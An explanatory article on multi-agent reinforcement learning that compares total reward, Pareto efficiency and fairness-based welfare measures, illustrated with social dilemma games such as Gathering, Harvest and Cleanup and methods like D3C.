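# Total reward and Pareto efficiency as objectives in multi-agent reinforcement learning

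## What total reward and Pareto efficiency each measure

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which several programs, called agents, learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Each agent observes the environment, acts, and receives a number called its reward. Over many repetitions, it adjusts its policy, the rule that turns its observations into actions, to collect more reward. An agent's return is the sum of its rewards over an episode, which is one complete run of the game.

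When agents have partly different goals, researchers usually judge the group by total reward, the sum of all the agents' returns. (With a fixed number of agents, the average return ranks outcomes identically.) Papers also call this sum the collective return, the utilitarian metric or simply efficiency, which is easy to confuse with Pareto efficiency, an older idea from economics. An outcome is Pareto-efficient when no feasible alternative would make one agent better off without making another worse off. Any outcome that maximizes total reward is Pareto-efficient, but the converse does not hold. Neither measure describes how the reward is divided among the agents.

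### Games with partly conflicting interests

The usual formal model is the Markov game. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines it by a set of agents, a set of states, and a set of actions and a separate reward function for each agent. At every step, all the agents act at once. The environment then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend on the old state and the combined action, and each agent receives its reward. For comparing policies, an outcome is the list of expected returns, one per agent.

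*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi et al., 2017) introduced a small game called Gathering. Two agents move about a grid and collect apples worth 1 each, which grow back after a fixed delay. Either agent can also fire a beam, and an agent hit twice is temporarily removed from the game. Firing gives no direct reward, but removing the other agent lets the one that remains collect all the apples. After training, agents fired often when apples were scarce or removal lasted long, and less when apples were plentiful.

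Gathering is a social dilemma, meaning that each agent gains by acting selfishly but all do worse if everyone acts selfishly. Leibo and colleagues first state the condition for two agents who each choose once whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets R if both cooperate and P if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets T and the cooperator gets S. The game is a social dilemma if R > P, R > S and 2R > T + S, and if the agents have at least one of two reasons to defect, greed (T > R) or fear (P > S). With both, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma, with greed alone it is Chicken, and with fear alone it is a Stag Hunt.

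In a game that lasts a thousand steps, cooperation is a learned policy rather than a single move. Leibo and colleagues therefore sort policies into cooperative and defecting ones (in Gathering, by how often an agent fires its beam), play them against each other, and check whether the returns satisfy the same inequalities as the payoffs in a matrix-game social dilemma. If they do, the game is a sequential social dilemma.

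The inequality 2R > T + S requires that two cooperators together earn more than an exploiter and its victim. Since R > P as well, mutual cooperation by definition has the highest total reward of the four outcomes, and it also gives both players the same reward. A researcher who tracks only the total in a symmetric two-player game will therefore not be badly misled.

With more than two agents, the safeguard 2R > T + S can be missing. *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (2024) gives a definition for any number of players, which requires that agents prefer mutual cooperation to both mutual defection and being exploited, and that greed or fear be present. The definition has no counterpart to 2R > T + S, so a game can meet it even if the total reward is highest when some agents work and others collect the rewards.

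The same gap can occur with only two agents if their payoffs are unequal. *Fairness over Equality* (2026) applies its conditions to each agent's own payoffs separately. Take a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the first agent has R = 3, P = 1, T = 4 and S = 0, and each of the second agent's payoffs is ten times as large. All the conditions hold. Assuming that a point of reward counts the same for both agents, mutual cooperation yields a total of 3 + 30 = 33, but letting the second agent exploit the first yields 0 + 40 = 40.

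### From the highest total to the Pareto frontier

One outcome Pareto-dominates another when it gives every agent at least as much reward and at least one agent more. An outcome is Pareto-efficient when no feasible outcome dominates it, and the Pareto frontier is the set of all efficient outcomes. These definitions compare rewards separately for each agent, whereas total reward lets one agent's gain offset another's loss.

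An outcome with the highest possible total is always efficient, and the proof takes two lines:

Suppose x has the highest feasible total and some feasible y dominates x. Then y gives no agent less than x does and at least one agent more, so y has a higher total than x, which contradicts the assumption that x has the highest.

A Pareto-efficient outcome need not maximise total reward, as the game of Chicken shows. Two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. In Garrido-Merchán's version (*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, 2026), each driver gets 6 if both swerve and 0 if neither does. If only one swerves, that driver gets 2 and the other gets 7. The outcome (7, 2) has a total of 9, below the 12 of (6, 6), but it is efficient because every other outcome gives the first driver less than 7. By symmetry, (2, 7) is efficient too. Three of the four outcomes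 are therefore efficient, but only (6, 6) maximises the total.

Even with only two agents and no unusual payoffs, an inefficient outcome can have a higher total reward than an efficient one. Chicken has an equilibrium (a pair of policies from which neither agent gains by departing alone) in which each driver swerves with probability two thirds. Each then earns 4.67 on average, for a total of 9.33. This equilibrium is inefficient because both drivers would be better off at (6, 6), but its total is higher than the 9 they earn in the efficient outcomes where only one driver swerves.

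Constant-sum games, in which one agent's gain is always another's loss, are the opposite extreme from cooperation. Total reward is the same for every outcome, so it cannot be used to rank outcomes, and every outcome is Pareto efficient.

### Weighted sums and the choice of equal weights

The two-line proof still holds when the agents' returns are weighted unequally, as long as every weight is strictly positive. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) contains a more general theorem for a single decision-maker with several objectives. Under this theorem, any policy that maximises a strictly increasing function of the objectives is efficient. A function is strictly increasing if its value always rises when one objective improves and no other gets worse. The theorem also applies to groups if each agent's return is treated as an objective.

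Efficiency therefore does not favor the plain sum over other weighted sums. In Chicken, if the first driver's reward has weight w and the second's has weight 1 − w, the outcome (6, 6) has a weighted total of 6 for any w, while (7, 2) has a total of 2 + 5w. So (7, 2), which is also efficient, maximizes the weighted total when w is above 0.8. A designer who adds up the returns has chosen to count every agent's reward equally, often without saying so.

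The weights have to be strictly positive to rule out dominated choices. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which one action yields a reward of 0.8 on the first objective and 0.7 on the second, and another yields 0.8 and 0.2. If all the weight is on the first objective, the two actions tie, and a maximiser may choose the second, which is dominated.

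Whether every efficient outcome can be selected by some set of weights depends on the shape of the feasible set. Suppose a two-agent game has only three possible outcomes, with rewards (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4). The last is efficient, but no weights select it. With weights that sum to one, its weighted sum is always 4, while the better of the other two scores at least 5. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) has a figure showing efficient points that no weighted sum selects.

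If the agents instead toss one shared coin to choose between (10, 0) and (0, 10), each gets 5 on average. Since (5, 5) dominates (4, 4), the point (4, 4) is no longer on the frontier. Randomising makes the feasible set convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. Qiu and colleagues prove that once policies may randomise, the feasible values form a convex polytope (a flat-sided solid), and the efficient policies are exactly those that maximise some weighted sum with strictly positive weights. For deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same situation, strictly positive weights still select efficient policies but may miss some.

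An older result in *Servant of Many Masters* (2017) requires only one random draw, at the start, to choose the policy that the agent follows to the end. This result is a little looser because it allows weights of zero.

These theorems concern a single decision-maker. With several agents, the randomness has to be shared. In the battle of the sexes, a game Murphy also discusses, a couple would rather be together than apart but disagree about where to go. Going to the opera together gives them rewards of (2, 1), going to the football together gives (1, 2), and going separately gives both nothing. If they both follow the same coin flip, each gets 1.5 on average, but if each flips a private coin, they go to different places half the time and average only 0.75 each. Garrido-Merchán notes that in learning systems the shared coin is a random seed that every policy reads before acting, so the policies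 can no longer run independently of one another.

In the same game, opera every night, football every night and the shared coin all have a total of 3, so the plain sum ranks them equally. Qiu and colleagues consider this a drawback of weighted sums in general. Where the frontier has a flat stretch, one set of weights gives every point on it the same score, and no other set makes a point in the middle score highest.

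### Nash welfare, maximin and the rules between them

A rule that turns the list of returns into one number, so as to rank outcomes, is a welfare function. Total reward is the simplest. Nash welfare is the product of the returns, or equivalently the sum of their logarithms, and researchers also refer to maximising it as proportional fairness. Maximin ranks outcomes by the return of the worst-off agent. (Game theorists use the same word for the return that an agent can guarantee itself against any opponents, which is a different thing.)

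*Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines both rules in terms of expected returns. A policy can therefore count as perfectly fair even if it favours a different agent in each episode, as with the coin toss between opera and football.

One formula covers all three rules. In *FairDICE* (2025), each return x adds x^(1−α)/(1−α) to the score, or log x when α is 1. The score becomes the total as α approaches 0, is Nash welfare at 1, and approaches maximin as α grows without limit. *α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning* (2026) turns this family into a training objective for groups. It adds up what each agent would gain from a policy change, giving less weight to agents whose returns are already higher. At α = 1 the weight is one divided by the agent's return, so Nash welfare acts like a weighted sum whose weights shift during learning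 to favour agents with lower returns.

*Procedural Fairness in Multi-Agent Bandits* (2026) gives a small example that shows how the rules differ. Three agents repeatedly choose, as a group, between two options. The first option gives a reward of 1 to agents 1 and 2, and the second gives a reward of 1 to agent 3. If the group takes the first option a fraction p of the time, the average returns are (p, p, 1 − p). Every value of p is Pareto efficient because any change in p lowers at least one agent's average return.

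The total reward is 1 + p, which is largest at p = 1, so maximizing it always selects the first option and leaves agent 3 with nothing. Maximin splits the time equally and gives each agent a half. The product p × p × (1 − p) is largest at p = 2/3, where the returns are 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3. At that point the weights, which change with the returns, are 1.5, 1.5 and 3, so the first option is worth 1.5 + 1.5 = 3, the same as the second, and moving time from one to the other no longer helps.

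Both alternatives to total reward have problems. Maximin can select a dominated outcome when there are ties, because it is not strictly increasing in each agent's return. For example, it ranks (7, 7, 9) and (7, 7, 7) equally. Nash welfare is the product of the agents' returns, so it is zero if any agent earns nothing, whatever the others earn, and it is not meaningful when returns are negative.

### Four outcomes side by side

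Suppose that three agents can reach exactly four outcomes, with no mixing between them.

| Outcome | Returns | Total reward | Nash welfare (product) | Worst-off agent | Pareto-efficient? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12, 12, 0 | 24 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| B | 7, 7, 7 | 21 | 343 | 7 | Yes |
| C | 6, 6, 6 | 18 | 216 | 6 | No, B dominates it |
| D | 12, 11, 0 | 23 | 0 | 0 | No, A dominates it |

Total reward ranks A first, even though A leaves one agent with nothing. Pareto efficiency rules out C and D but does not rank A against B. Nash welfare and maximin both rank B first. Even a little concern for the worst-off is enough to favor B. In the family of rules with parameter α, where α = 0 is total reward and α = 1 is Nash welfare, the preference switches from A to B at an α of about 0.25.

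Outcome D is Pareto inefficient, because the second agent could have had one more point without any other agent losing reward. In an experiment, D would still look better than B on a chart of total reward, by 23 to 21. Going from B to D, two agents gain 5 and 4 and the third loses 7, so the total rises by 2.

Measures of equality have the opposite weakness, since they can miss differences in how much reward agents receive. The equality metric in this literature, one minus the Gini coefficient (a standard index of inequality), gives B and C the same perfect score, although every agent prefers B. The sustainability metric, the average time step at which agents collect positive rewards, cannot be calculated from a list of returns.

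The example also assumes that the roles are fixed. If the agents could take turns being the one who gets nothing in A, each would average 8, which is better than B for all three, and the total would still be 24. Whether a high total has to come with an unequal split depends on whether the environment allows such rotation and whether the agents learn it.

### What a learned total can establish

The theorem applies to policies that exactly maximise total reward. A learning algorithm may not find such a policy, and a policy with a high total can still be dominated, as D is. If a policy's total is below the maximum by some amount, any outcome that dominates it can increase the agents' combined reward by at most that amount. D's total is 1 below the maximum, and A, which dominates D, has a total exactly 1 higher.

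Using the bound requires knowing the maximum total reward, which is unknown in most environments. Even in Gathering, where two agents each choose among eight actions at each of a thousand steps, there are more than 10^1800 possible sequences of joint actions. Finding the Pareto frontier is just as hard as finding the maximum.

In Cleanup, a game in which apples grow only if some agents spend time cleaning a river, *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (2026) found that agents of different kinds reached higher overall efficiency when trained on a proportional-fairness objective than when trained on the sum of returns. If efficiency there means total reward, as it usually does, training on the sum must have stopped short of the maximum, since no other objective could produce a higher total.

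An outcome with a lower total reward than another cannot Pareto-dominate it. Any further conclusion about how the two compare requires each agent's separate return. Given those returns, finding a single outcome that dominates a learned one proves that the learned one is inefficient. Proving that it is efficient requires ruling out every alternative, which is rarely possible in experimental papers.

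Qiu and colleagues analyse a measure of distance from the frontier called the Pareto suboptimality gap. Roughly, it is the smallest amount that one would have to add to every agent's return so that no efficient outcome is better for everyone. The gap for C is 1, because B gives each agent 1 more. The gap for D is 0, even though A dominates it, because the first agent already has 12 and no outcome offers more. A gap of zero therefore shows only weak efficiency, meaning that no outcome is strictly better for every agent. Computing the gap also requires knowing the frontier.

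These problems don't arise in much of multi-agent learning, which studies team games, where every agent receives the same reward at every step. All agents therefore have equal returns, and the total, the worst-off return and (for positive returns) the product rise and fall together. An outcome is efficient exactly when the shared return is as high as possible. Garrido-Merchán calls this the only setting in which "the word 'optimal' is unambiguous". The remaining difficulty is getting separate agents to coordinate on the same optimum when there are several.

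The agents' returns can always be added up to give a single reward, even in games with mixed interests, so Murphy's warning that defining one may be impossible is too strong if taken literally. But there may be no reason to think that each agent wants the sum. Training on total reward imposes agreement by giving every agent the group's sum as its reward, which converts the mixed game into a team game. For the learners, A = (12, 12, 0) becomes (24, 24, 24) and B = (7, 7, 7) becomes (21, 21, 21). A then dominates B, although neither dominates the other in the original game.

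## How total reward rose through exclusion in the Harvest game

Total reward can also be used only as a score, while each agent learns from its own reward alone. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) used it this way in a game about overharvesting. The agents began with plentiful apples, then learned to harvest every apple on the map. Total reward later recovered to slightly above its starting level because the agents had learned to knock one another out of the game.

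### The rules of the game

Twelve agents move around a grid and collect apples, each worth a reward of 1. After 1,000 steps the episode ends and the map resets. Apples grow back, but only near other apples. At each step, the chance that an empty site regrows its apple depends on how many apples remain within a radius of two squares:

| Apples nearby | Chance of regrowth per step |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
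| 1 or 2 | 0.01 |
| 3 or 4 | 0.05 |
| 5 or more | 0.1 |

A site in a dense patch takes about 10 steps to regrow on average, and a site with a single neighbour takes about 100. Once a patch is bare, nothing grows there until the next episode.

An agent that picks the last apples in a patch keeps the whole reward, while all the agents share the loss of future apples. Leaving the last apples benefits an agent only if no other agent picks them first. When Perolat and colleagues trained one agent alone on a small map, where no other agent could take the apples it left, it learned a nearly optimal policy that kept the apples growing.

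Agents can also fire a beam that removes any agent it hits from the game for 25 steps. A hit gives neither agent a direct reward or penalty, but the removed agent cannot collect apples during that time, and the agent that fired has spent time chasing and aiming.

Each agent sees only the part of the map around it and learns independently with a deep Q-network (DQN), an algorithm that estimates the future reward from each possible action and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. Perolat and colleagues called this environment the commons game. Later papers renamed it Harvest and then Commons Harvest, according to *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023).

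### Four measures of the group

For a single learner, the return is the natural score. For groups with mixed incentives, Perolat and colleagues argue, there is "no scalar metric that can adequately track the state of the system". They introduced four measures instead. For an episode with N agents and T steps, where Rᵢ is the return of agent i, the formulas are as follows, with U, S and P averaged over episodes:

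- Total reward: U = Σᵢ Rᵢ / T
- Equality: E = 1 − Σᵢ Σⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| / (2N Σᵢ Rᵢ), which is one minus the Gini coefficient
- Sustainability: S = Σᵢ tᵢ / N, where tᵢ is the average time step at which agent i receives a positive reward
- Peace: P = (NT − Z) / T, where Z is the number of steps spent in time-out, added up over all agents

Dividing by T turns the total into apples per step, which leaves the ranking unchanged when all episodes have the same length. Peace is the average number of agents in play, so with twelve agents it can be at most 12.

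### Plenty, depletion and recovery

Training on a large open map went through three phases. For roughly the first 900 episodes, apples stayed plentiful. The agents at first moved at random and picked up apples when they came across them, and total reward was close to its peak. The agents found no benefit in firing the beam and soon stopped, so peace rose.

From about episode 900, the agents were good enough at finding apples to strip the map. At the low point, the apples ran out about 500 steps into the episode, and the group collected less than half as many as it had when the agents moved at random.

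The recovery began around episode 1500. Agents learned that when apples were scarce, they could hit a rival and take the apples it would have taken. They then started doing this when apples were more abundant too. Each hit removed an agent from the map for 25 steps, which gave the patches time to regrow. Total reward and sustainability rose to slightly above their original levels, while peace steadily fell.

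Agents must fire often for this to work, because one hit removes only 25 of the 12,000 agent-steps in an episode. Reducing the average population from twelve to nine would take 120 hits.

Total reward and sustainability are almost the same at the beginning and end of training. The peace measure distinguishes the two stages, because the agents are clumsy harvesters who leave one another alone early on, but by the end they are skilled and spend part of each episode in time-out.

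Two papers from 2026 describe the third phase differently. In *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?*, Caftory, Zemach and colleagues write that agents adopt more sustainable harvesting strategies. *Gossip Agents* attributes the recovery to the exclusion of competitors rather than voluntary restraint. A control experiment in the 2017 paper by Perolat and colleagues supports the exclusion account. When they disabled the beam, sustainability was considerably lower, and agents frequently exhausted the apples before the episode ended.

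The recovery also depends on the learning algorithm. Caftory and colleagues reproduced it with DQN after many training steps. With proximal policy optimization (PPO), a more widely used method that learns only from recent experience, their agents depleted the apples and never recovered, even after prolonged training. They suggest that once every agent is overharvesting, PPO has no other kind of experience to learn from, whereas DQN keeps replaying older episodes. They did not test this explanation directly.

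### Territories, walls and the decision to tag

To study exclusion more closely, Perolat and colleagues ran the game with only one of the twelve agents able to fire. That agent learned to guard a small territory and earned more than the others. It harvested sustainably inside the territory, where it could expect to keep what it left growing, while the other eleven generally depleted the rest of the map.

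In another experiment, all twelve agents could fire, and the map had four regions enclosed by walls. Regions with a single entrance are easier to defend, and returns were more unequal on maps that had them. The first agent to learn to guard a region could take most of the apples for a long time. Its advantage eventually faded if the regions were equally rich, but if one region was richer, the other agents never caught up. On maps with extra entrances or no interior walls, the first agent to learn gained no lasting advantage.

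When researchers calculate the equality metric separately for each episode, the score is the same whether one agent always wins or the agents take turns. Two agents that alternate between returns of (10, 0) and (0, 10) score 0.5 in every episode, although both average 5. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) avoid this by averaging each agent's return over many episodes before comparing agents.

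Perolat and colleagues also asked whether an agent does better if it learns to fire the beam. They simulated groups with different numbers of taggers, which use the beam, and non-taggers, which do not. They plotted the results in a Schelling diagram, which shows the average return from each choice against the number of other players who choose not to tag. After 3,000 episodes of training, tagging gave a higher average return than not tagging, whatever the others did. The only equilibrium of this simplified game is therefore for all twelve players to tag. But the average return over the whole group was highest with seven non-taggers and five taggers.

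The diagram also shows that once more than five agents were not tagging, each additional non-tagger raised the returns of the remaining taggers and lowered those of the other non-taggers.

The paper calls the equilibrium socially deficient, meaning here that its total reward is below the maximum. Whether it is also Pareto-dominated depends on how the roles are assigned. In an invented example, each agent earns 10 when all twelve tag, while in the mixed group the five taggers earn 20 each and the seven non-taggers earn 8 each. The average rises from 10 to 13, but the seven non-taggers are worse off.

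However, if the agents drew lots for the roles before each episode, each would expect to earn 13. The same argument applies to the real diagram if the agents are interchangeable. A lottery over roles gives each agent the higher group average, so it dominates universal tagging in expectation. Self-interested agents would not keep to the lottery, because any agent that drew a non-tagging role would gain by tagging anyway.

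### Defects of the equality metric

If one of N agents collects the entire reward R, the Gini coefficient is (N − 1)/N rather than 1. In that case, N − 1 pairs of agents differ by R, and the double sum counts each pair twice, which gives 2(N − 1)R / (2NR). The lowest possible equality score is therefore 1/N, or 0.5 for two agents and about 0.08 for twelve. *Beyond Task Performance* (2026), which applies the coefficient to the workloads of two foragers, notes that it cannot exceed 0.5 for two agents. Equality scores from groups of different sizes need a correction before they can be compared.

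Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, replace N with N − 1 in the denominator, so that a monopoly scores 0 in a group of any size. The drawback is that groups of different sizes can then get different scores for the same proportional split. In both (10, 0) and (10, 10, 0, 0), half the agents share everything equally and the other half have nothing. The original formula gives both outcomes 0.5, while the corrected one gives 0 and 0.33.

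Negative returns are a more serious problem. They could not occur in the 2017 game, but Hughes, Leibo and colleagues replaced the time-out with a fine in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (2018), which tested agents that dislike unequal rewards. In the version that Wei and colleagues use, a hit takes 50 points from the target and 1 from the shooter. With returns of (10, −8), the Gini coefficient is 4.5 and equality is −3.5. With (−2, −10), the total is negative, so the coefficient is also negative and equality is 1.33, above the value of 1 for perfect equality. With (10, −10), the formula divides by zero because the total is zero.

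Negative totals occur in practice. In the seven-agent groups that Mohamed and colleagues trained on Harvest with fines, one type of inequity-averse agent finished with an average total of −1,935. Only the beam can make a total negative, since apples never carry a negative reward.

Even without fines, the metric is unstable when returns are small. Returns of (1, 0) give an equality of 0.5, while (101, 100) gives 0.998, although the gap is one apple in both cases. If nobody collects anything, equality is undefined. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (Oin, Zou and Wang, 2026) adds a small constant to the denominator to prevent division by zero, so a group that earns nothing counts as perfectly equal.

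The equality metric depends only on the agents' shares of the total reward, so agents who all collect equally little score as high as agents who all collect equally large amounts. In Harvest, a depleted map tends to leave all the agents with equally low rewards. Wei and colleagues trained pairs of agents and found that selfish ones had an equality of 0.99, the highest of the four methods they compared, but left hardly any apples on the map by the end of the episode.

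Equality can fall even when no agent's return falls. If two agents' returns change from (5, 5) to (5, 15), equality drops from 1 to 0.75, and destroying the ten extra apples would bring it back to 1.

### Defects of the sustainability and peace metrics

The sustainability metric measures when agents collect apples, regardless of how many they collect, so a much smaller harvest can score higher. If two agents each pick one apple at step 900, sustainability is 900. If they each pick 100 apples at a steady pace throughout the episode, it is about 500.

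The metric also gives every agent the same weight. Suppose one agent picks 99 apples at an average time step of 100, and another picks a single apple at step 900. Sustainability is (100 + 900)/2 = 500, the same as for a steady harvest, although one agent picked 99 of the 100 apples early. Averaging over apples instead of agents would give 108. An agent that picks nothing has no average time, so researchers have to decide whether to leave it out.

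The metric also doesn't measure how many apples are left at the end. The map resets after 1,000 steps, so any apples left then are wasted reward. A group that maximises its total should protect the patches for most of the episode and then strip them just before the reset. This would also raise the sustainability score, because the final harvest comes late.

The peace metric has similar limits. In a thousand-step episode, hitting each of the twelve agents once produces 300 steps of time-out and a peace score of 11.7. Hitting one agent twelve times gives the same score, although it keeps that agent out for almost a third of the episode. Shots that miss do not affect the score. Peace can also rise if agents learn to stay away from a guarded territory, even though they are still excluded from it.

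### How later studies changed the measures

Total reward has remained the common standard. Du and colleagues found that all the methods they reviewed for mixed-motive games used it, with little consensus on other metrics. They found sustainability and equality in three later papers, and their list of metrics omits peace. Hughes and colleagues reported the number of apples consumed alongside total reward, which is sensible when fines can make the two differ.

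Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026) still report all four measures for twelve-agent Harvest in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*. The recent paper *α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning* uses fewer, mainly comparing total apples and the Gini coefficient. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) applies the 2017 equality formula to language-model agents that share a resource.

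Caftory and colleagues also keep all four measures and use them as training targets. They divide peace by N as well, so that it runs from 0 to 1. After each episode, they score the whole group on a chosen measure. A neural network learns from comparisons between episodes to predict rewards for individual actions, and agents train on those predictions instead of on apples. Training on total reward got PPO agents out of the depletion phase, but equality steadily declined in one of the two versions. When the target was total reward multiplied by equality, both versions ended with high equality.

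*Phi-Actor-Critic* (2026) calls the same product of total reward and equality the "Sustainability Index", although the product does not measure when agents harvest. *Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Fairness Guarantees using Lorenz Dominance* (2024) calls it Sen welfare, after the economist Amartya Sen.

Multiplying total reward by equality avoids some of the defects of using equality alone. The product equals the sum of min(Rᵢ, Rⱼ) over all ordered pairs of agents, including each agent paired with itself, divided by N. With three agents, the lowest return has weight 5/3, the middle one 1 and the highest 1/3. Every weight is positive, so the product rises whenever one agent gains and nobody loses. In the example above, the change from (5, 5) to (5, 15) raises it from 10 to 15.

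So any outcome with the highest feasible product is Pareto-efficient, as is any outcome with the highest total reward. The pairwise form can also be used when returns are negative. With the corrected equality metric of Wei and colleagues, the weight on the highest return falls to exactly zero, so an outcome with the highest product is no longer guaranteed to be Pareto-efficient.

### What group scores reveal about Pareto efficiency

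The 2017 training curves show only group measures, so they don't show whether the recovery left every agent better off than during the depletion. It probably did on the open map, because the total more than doubled from its low point and, on a smaller map without interior walls, no agent kept a lasting lead. If long-run returns were close to equal, all twelve agents gained. Even then, the recovered outcome would not necessarily be Pareto efficient, and the lottery over tagging roles suggests that it was not.

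With two agents, total reward and equality are enough to calculate each agent's return. Wei and colleagues report a total of 0.49 apples per step and an equality of 0.99 for their selfish pair, which gives returns of about 247 and 243 over 1,000 steps. The pair trained with their method, which teaches agents to value both the other's reward and an even split, had a total of 0.72 and an equality of 0.96, or returns of about 374 and 346. The worse-off agent in the second pair earned more than the better-off agent in the first, so the second outcome Pareto-dominates the first despite its lower equality.

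This calculation fails with three or more agents. Returns of (12, 6, 6) and (10, 10, 4) have the same total, 24, and the same equality, 0.83. Compared with a starting point of (5, 5, 5), only the first is a Pareto improvement, because the second reduces one agent's return from 5 to 4. A chart of total reward and equality could not distinguish them. Adding sustainability and peace would not help, since neither depends on how many apples each agent collects.

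Reporting the lowest return helps considerably in showing whether a higher total left any agent worse off. In the Harvest experiments of Mohamed and colleagues, seven agents trained with ordinary PPO had a total reward of 211, a sustainability score of 46 and a lowest return of 27.9. In another group, each agent received a bonus that grew with the other agents' average reward. This group's total was 657 and its sustainability score was 195, both more than three times as high, but its lowest return was 0.6. Every agent in the ordinary group had earned at least 27.9, so the last-place agent was worse off with the bonus, and the change was not a Pareto improvement. Almost all the extra apples went to one agent.

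A control group in the same study had a smaller rise in total reward, to 302, but its lowest individual return was 31.2. These agents received no information about the others, and the study only rescaled each agent's own reward. Ordinary PPO agents averaged 30.1 with little spread, so the control came close to improving every agent's return and may have done so.

Individual returns settle such comparisons directly. *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (2025) plots them for a four-agent version of Harvest in which two agents start near the apples and two start farther away. Training on the collective objective left the distant pair with lower returns. In a different game, where two players spend chips to reach a goal, *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) records the most each player could earn without interacting and tests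 whether the actual outcome Pareto-dominates that baseline.

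## Who cleans and who eats when Cleanup agents are trained on total reward

Hughes and colleagues introduced Cleanup alongside their version of Harvest. Some agents in Cleanup have to clean, which earns them no reward, whereas an agent in Harvest can still eat while it helps the group by holding back. A group in Cleanup can therefore harvest many apples while some of its members never eat one.

### The rules of Cleanup

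Five agents share a map with an apple field on one side and a river on the other. An agent gets a reward of 1 for each apple it eats. At every step, new waste enters the river with probability 0.5, until waste covers 40% of it. Apples grow more slowly as the waste builds up, and at 40% they stop growing. Each episode begins with the river just past that limit, so no agent can eat until at least one of them has cleaned up some of the waste.

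An agent cleans by going to the river and firing a short-range beam at the waste. Cleaning earns no reward, and an agent at the river cannot pick apples. Agents can also fine one another, as in Hughes and colleagues' version of Harvest.

An agent earns more by staying in the field as long as others keep the river clean. If every agent stays there, nothing grows and no one earns anything. Hughes and colleagues confirmed this pattern by training groups in which some agents had no cleaning beam. They classify Cleanup as a public goods dilemma, in which individuals make a sacrifice to provide something that everyone uses.

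Later studies vary the map and the number of agents. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) uses a seven-agent version in which waste builds up faster than one agent can clear it, so at least two have to clean at the same time.

### Why the highest total favours fixed roles

An apple adds 1 to the total reward no matter which agent eats it. To maximise the total, a group must clean enough to keep apples growing while giving up as little harvesting time as possible. The river and the field are apart, so an agent that switches between cleaning and harvesting loses some steps to walking.

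In an invented example with five agents, two working full time keep the river clean, an agent in the field picks one apple every two steps, and the walk between the two places takes 20 steps. In a 1,000-step episode, fixed roles give returns of (500, 500, 500, 0, 0), a total of 1,500. If the agents instead rotate, each cleans for about 400 steps. A good schedule needs only four swaps, and each swap leaves the field one picker short for 20 steps, which loses 10 apples. The total falls to 1,460, or about 292 each. Fixed roles therefore have the higher total reward, but by less than 3%.

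Swapping roles between episodes would avoid the walking. Each agent would average 300, but the total would stay at 1,500, the same as with fixed roles, so training on it would not favour swapping. The agents would also need some way to know whose turn it was.

Mohamed and colleagues ran into this difficulty in Escape Room, a simpler game in which about half the agents must lose 1 point each to pull a lever before the others can leave and collect 10. In every group that learned to escape, the same agents took the loss every time. Giving each agent a running record of who had been ahead spread the losses but sharply reduced total reward, because the agents had no signal for who should pull the lever next.

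Every agent trained on total reward receives the group's sum, so with the fixed roles above, a cleaner's training reward is 1,500, the same as an eater's, even though the cleaner picks no apples. If the cleaner stops cleaning to eat apples, waste fills the river and the group loses more reward than the cleaner adds. If it swaps roles with an eater, the sum stays the same. Neither change raises the cleaner's training reward, so training does not reinforce leaving the role.

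### Three eaters and two cleaners

In *D3C*, Gemp, McKee and colleagues (2022) compared three ways of training five agents on Cleanup, with ten runs of each. In the first, each agent learned from its own reward. In the second, every agent learned from the group's total reward. In the third, the D3C method, each agent also learned how much to mix its reward with the others'.

Training on total reward always produced three agents that ate and two that cleaned. If the three eaters earned equal amounts, the equality metric would be 0.6, even though the two cleaners earned nothing. The D3C agents took turns at both jobs, and all five earned something. They also did better, individually and as a group, than agents trained only on their own rewards.

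Gemp and colleagues plot individual returns for three randomly chosen runs as running averages over the whole of training. The curves show that every D3C agent ate at some stage, but not that the agents rotated roles within an episode, because roles that shifted slowly during training could produce the same curves.

Fixed cleaners can also appear when agents are not trained on total reward. When Hughes and colleagues penalised agents for earning more than others, the successful groups had two agents that consistently did a lot of cleaning.

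### How D3C mixes rewards

The method aims to lower the price of anarchy, a measure of how much a group loses when its members act selfishly. When the group wants to minimize a quantity such as travel time, the price of anarchy is the total at the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total. In one of Gemp and colleagues' examples, four drivers all take the same route after a shortcut opens, and each commute lengthens from 65 minutes to 80, so the price of anarchy is 80/65, or about 1.23.

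Computing this ratio exactly is impractical in a game like Cleanup. D3C agents instead adjust their incentives by trial and error:

1. Each agent holds a list of weights, one for every agent including itself, that sum to 1. They determine how its reward is shared out. At the start, an agent keeps 0.99 of its reward and splits the remaining 0.01 equally among the others.
2. At every step, all the agents announce their rewards. Agent i then learns from the mixed reward Σⱼ Aⱼᵢ rⱼ, where rⱼ is agent j's reward and Aⱼᵢ is the share of it that agent j assigns to agent i.
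3. The agent shifts its weights slightly in a random direction and trains with the shifted weights for between 5 and 10 rounds.
4. It compares its average return with that of the previous trial. If the return has fallen, it moves its original weights in the opposite direction to the shift. Otherwise it leaves them alone.
5. It draws a new random shift and repeats the process.

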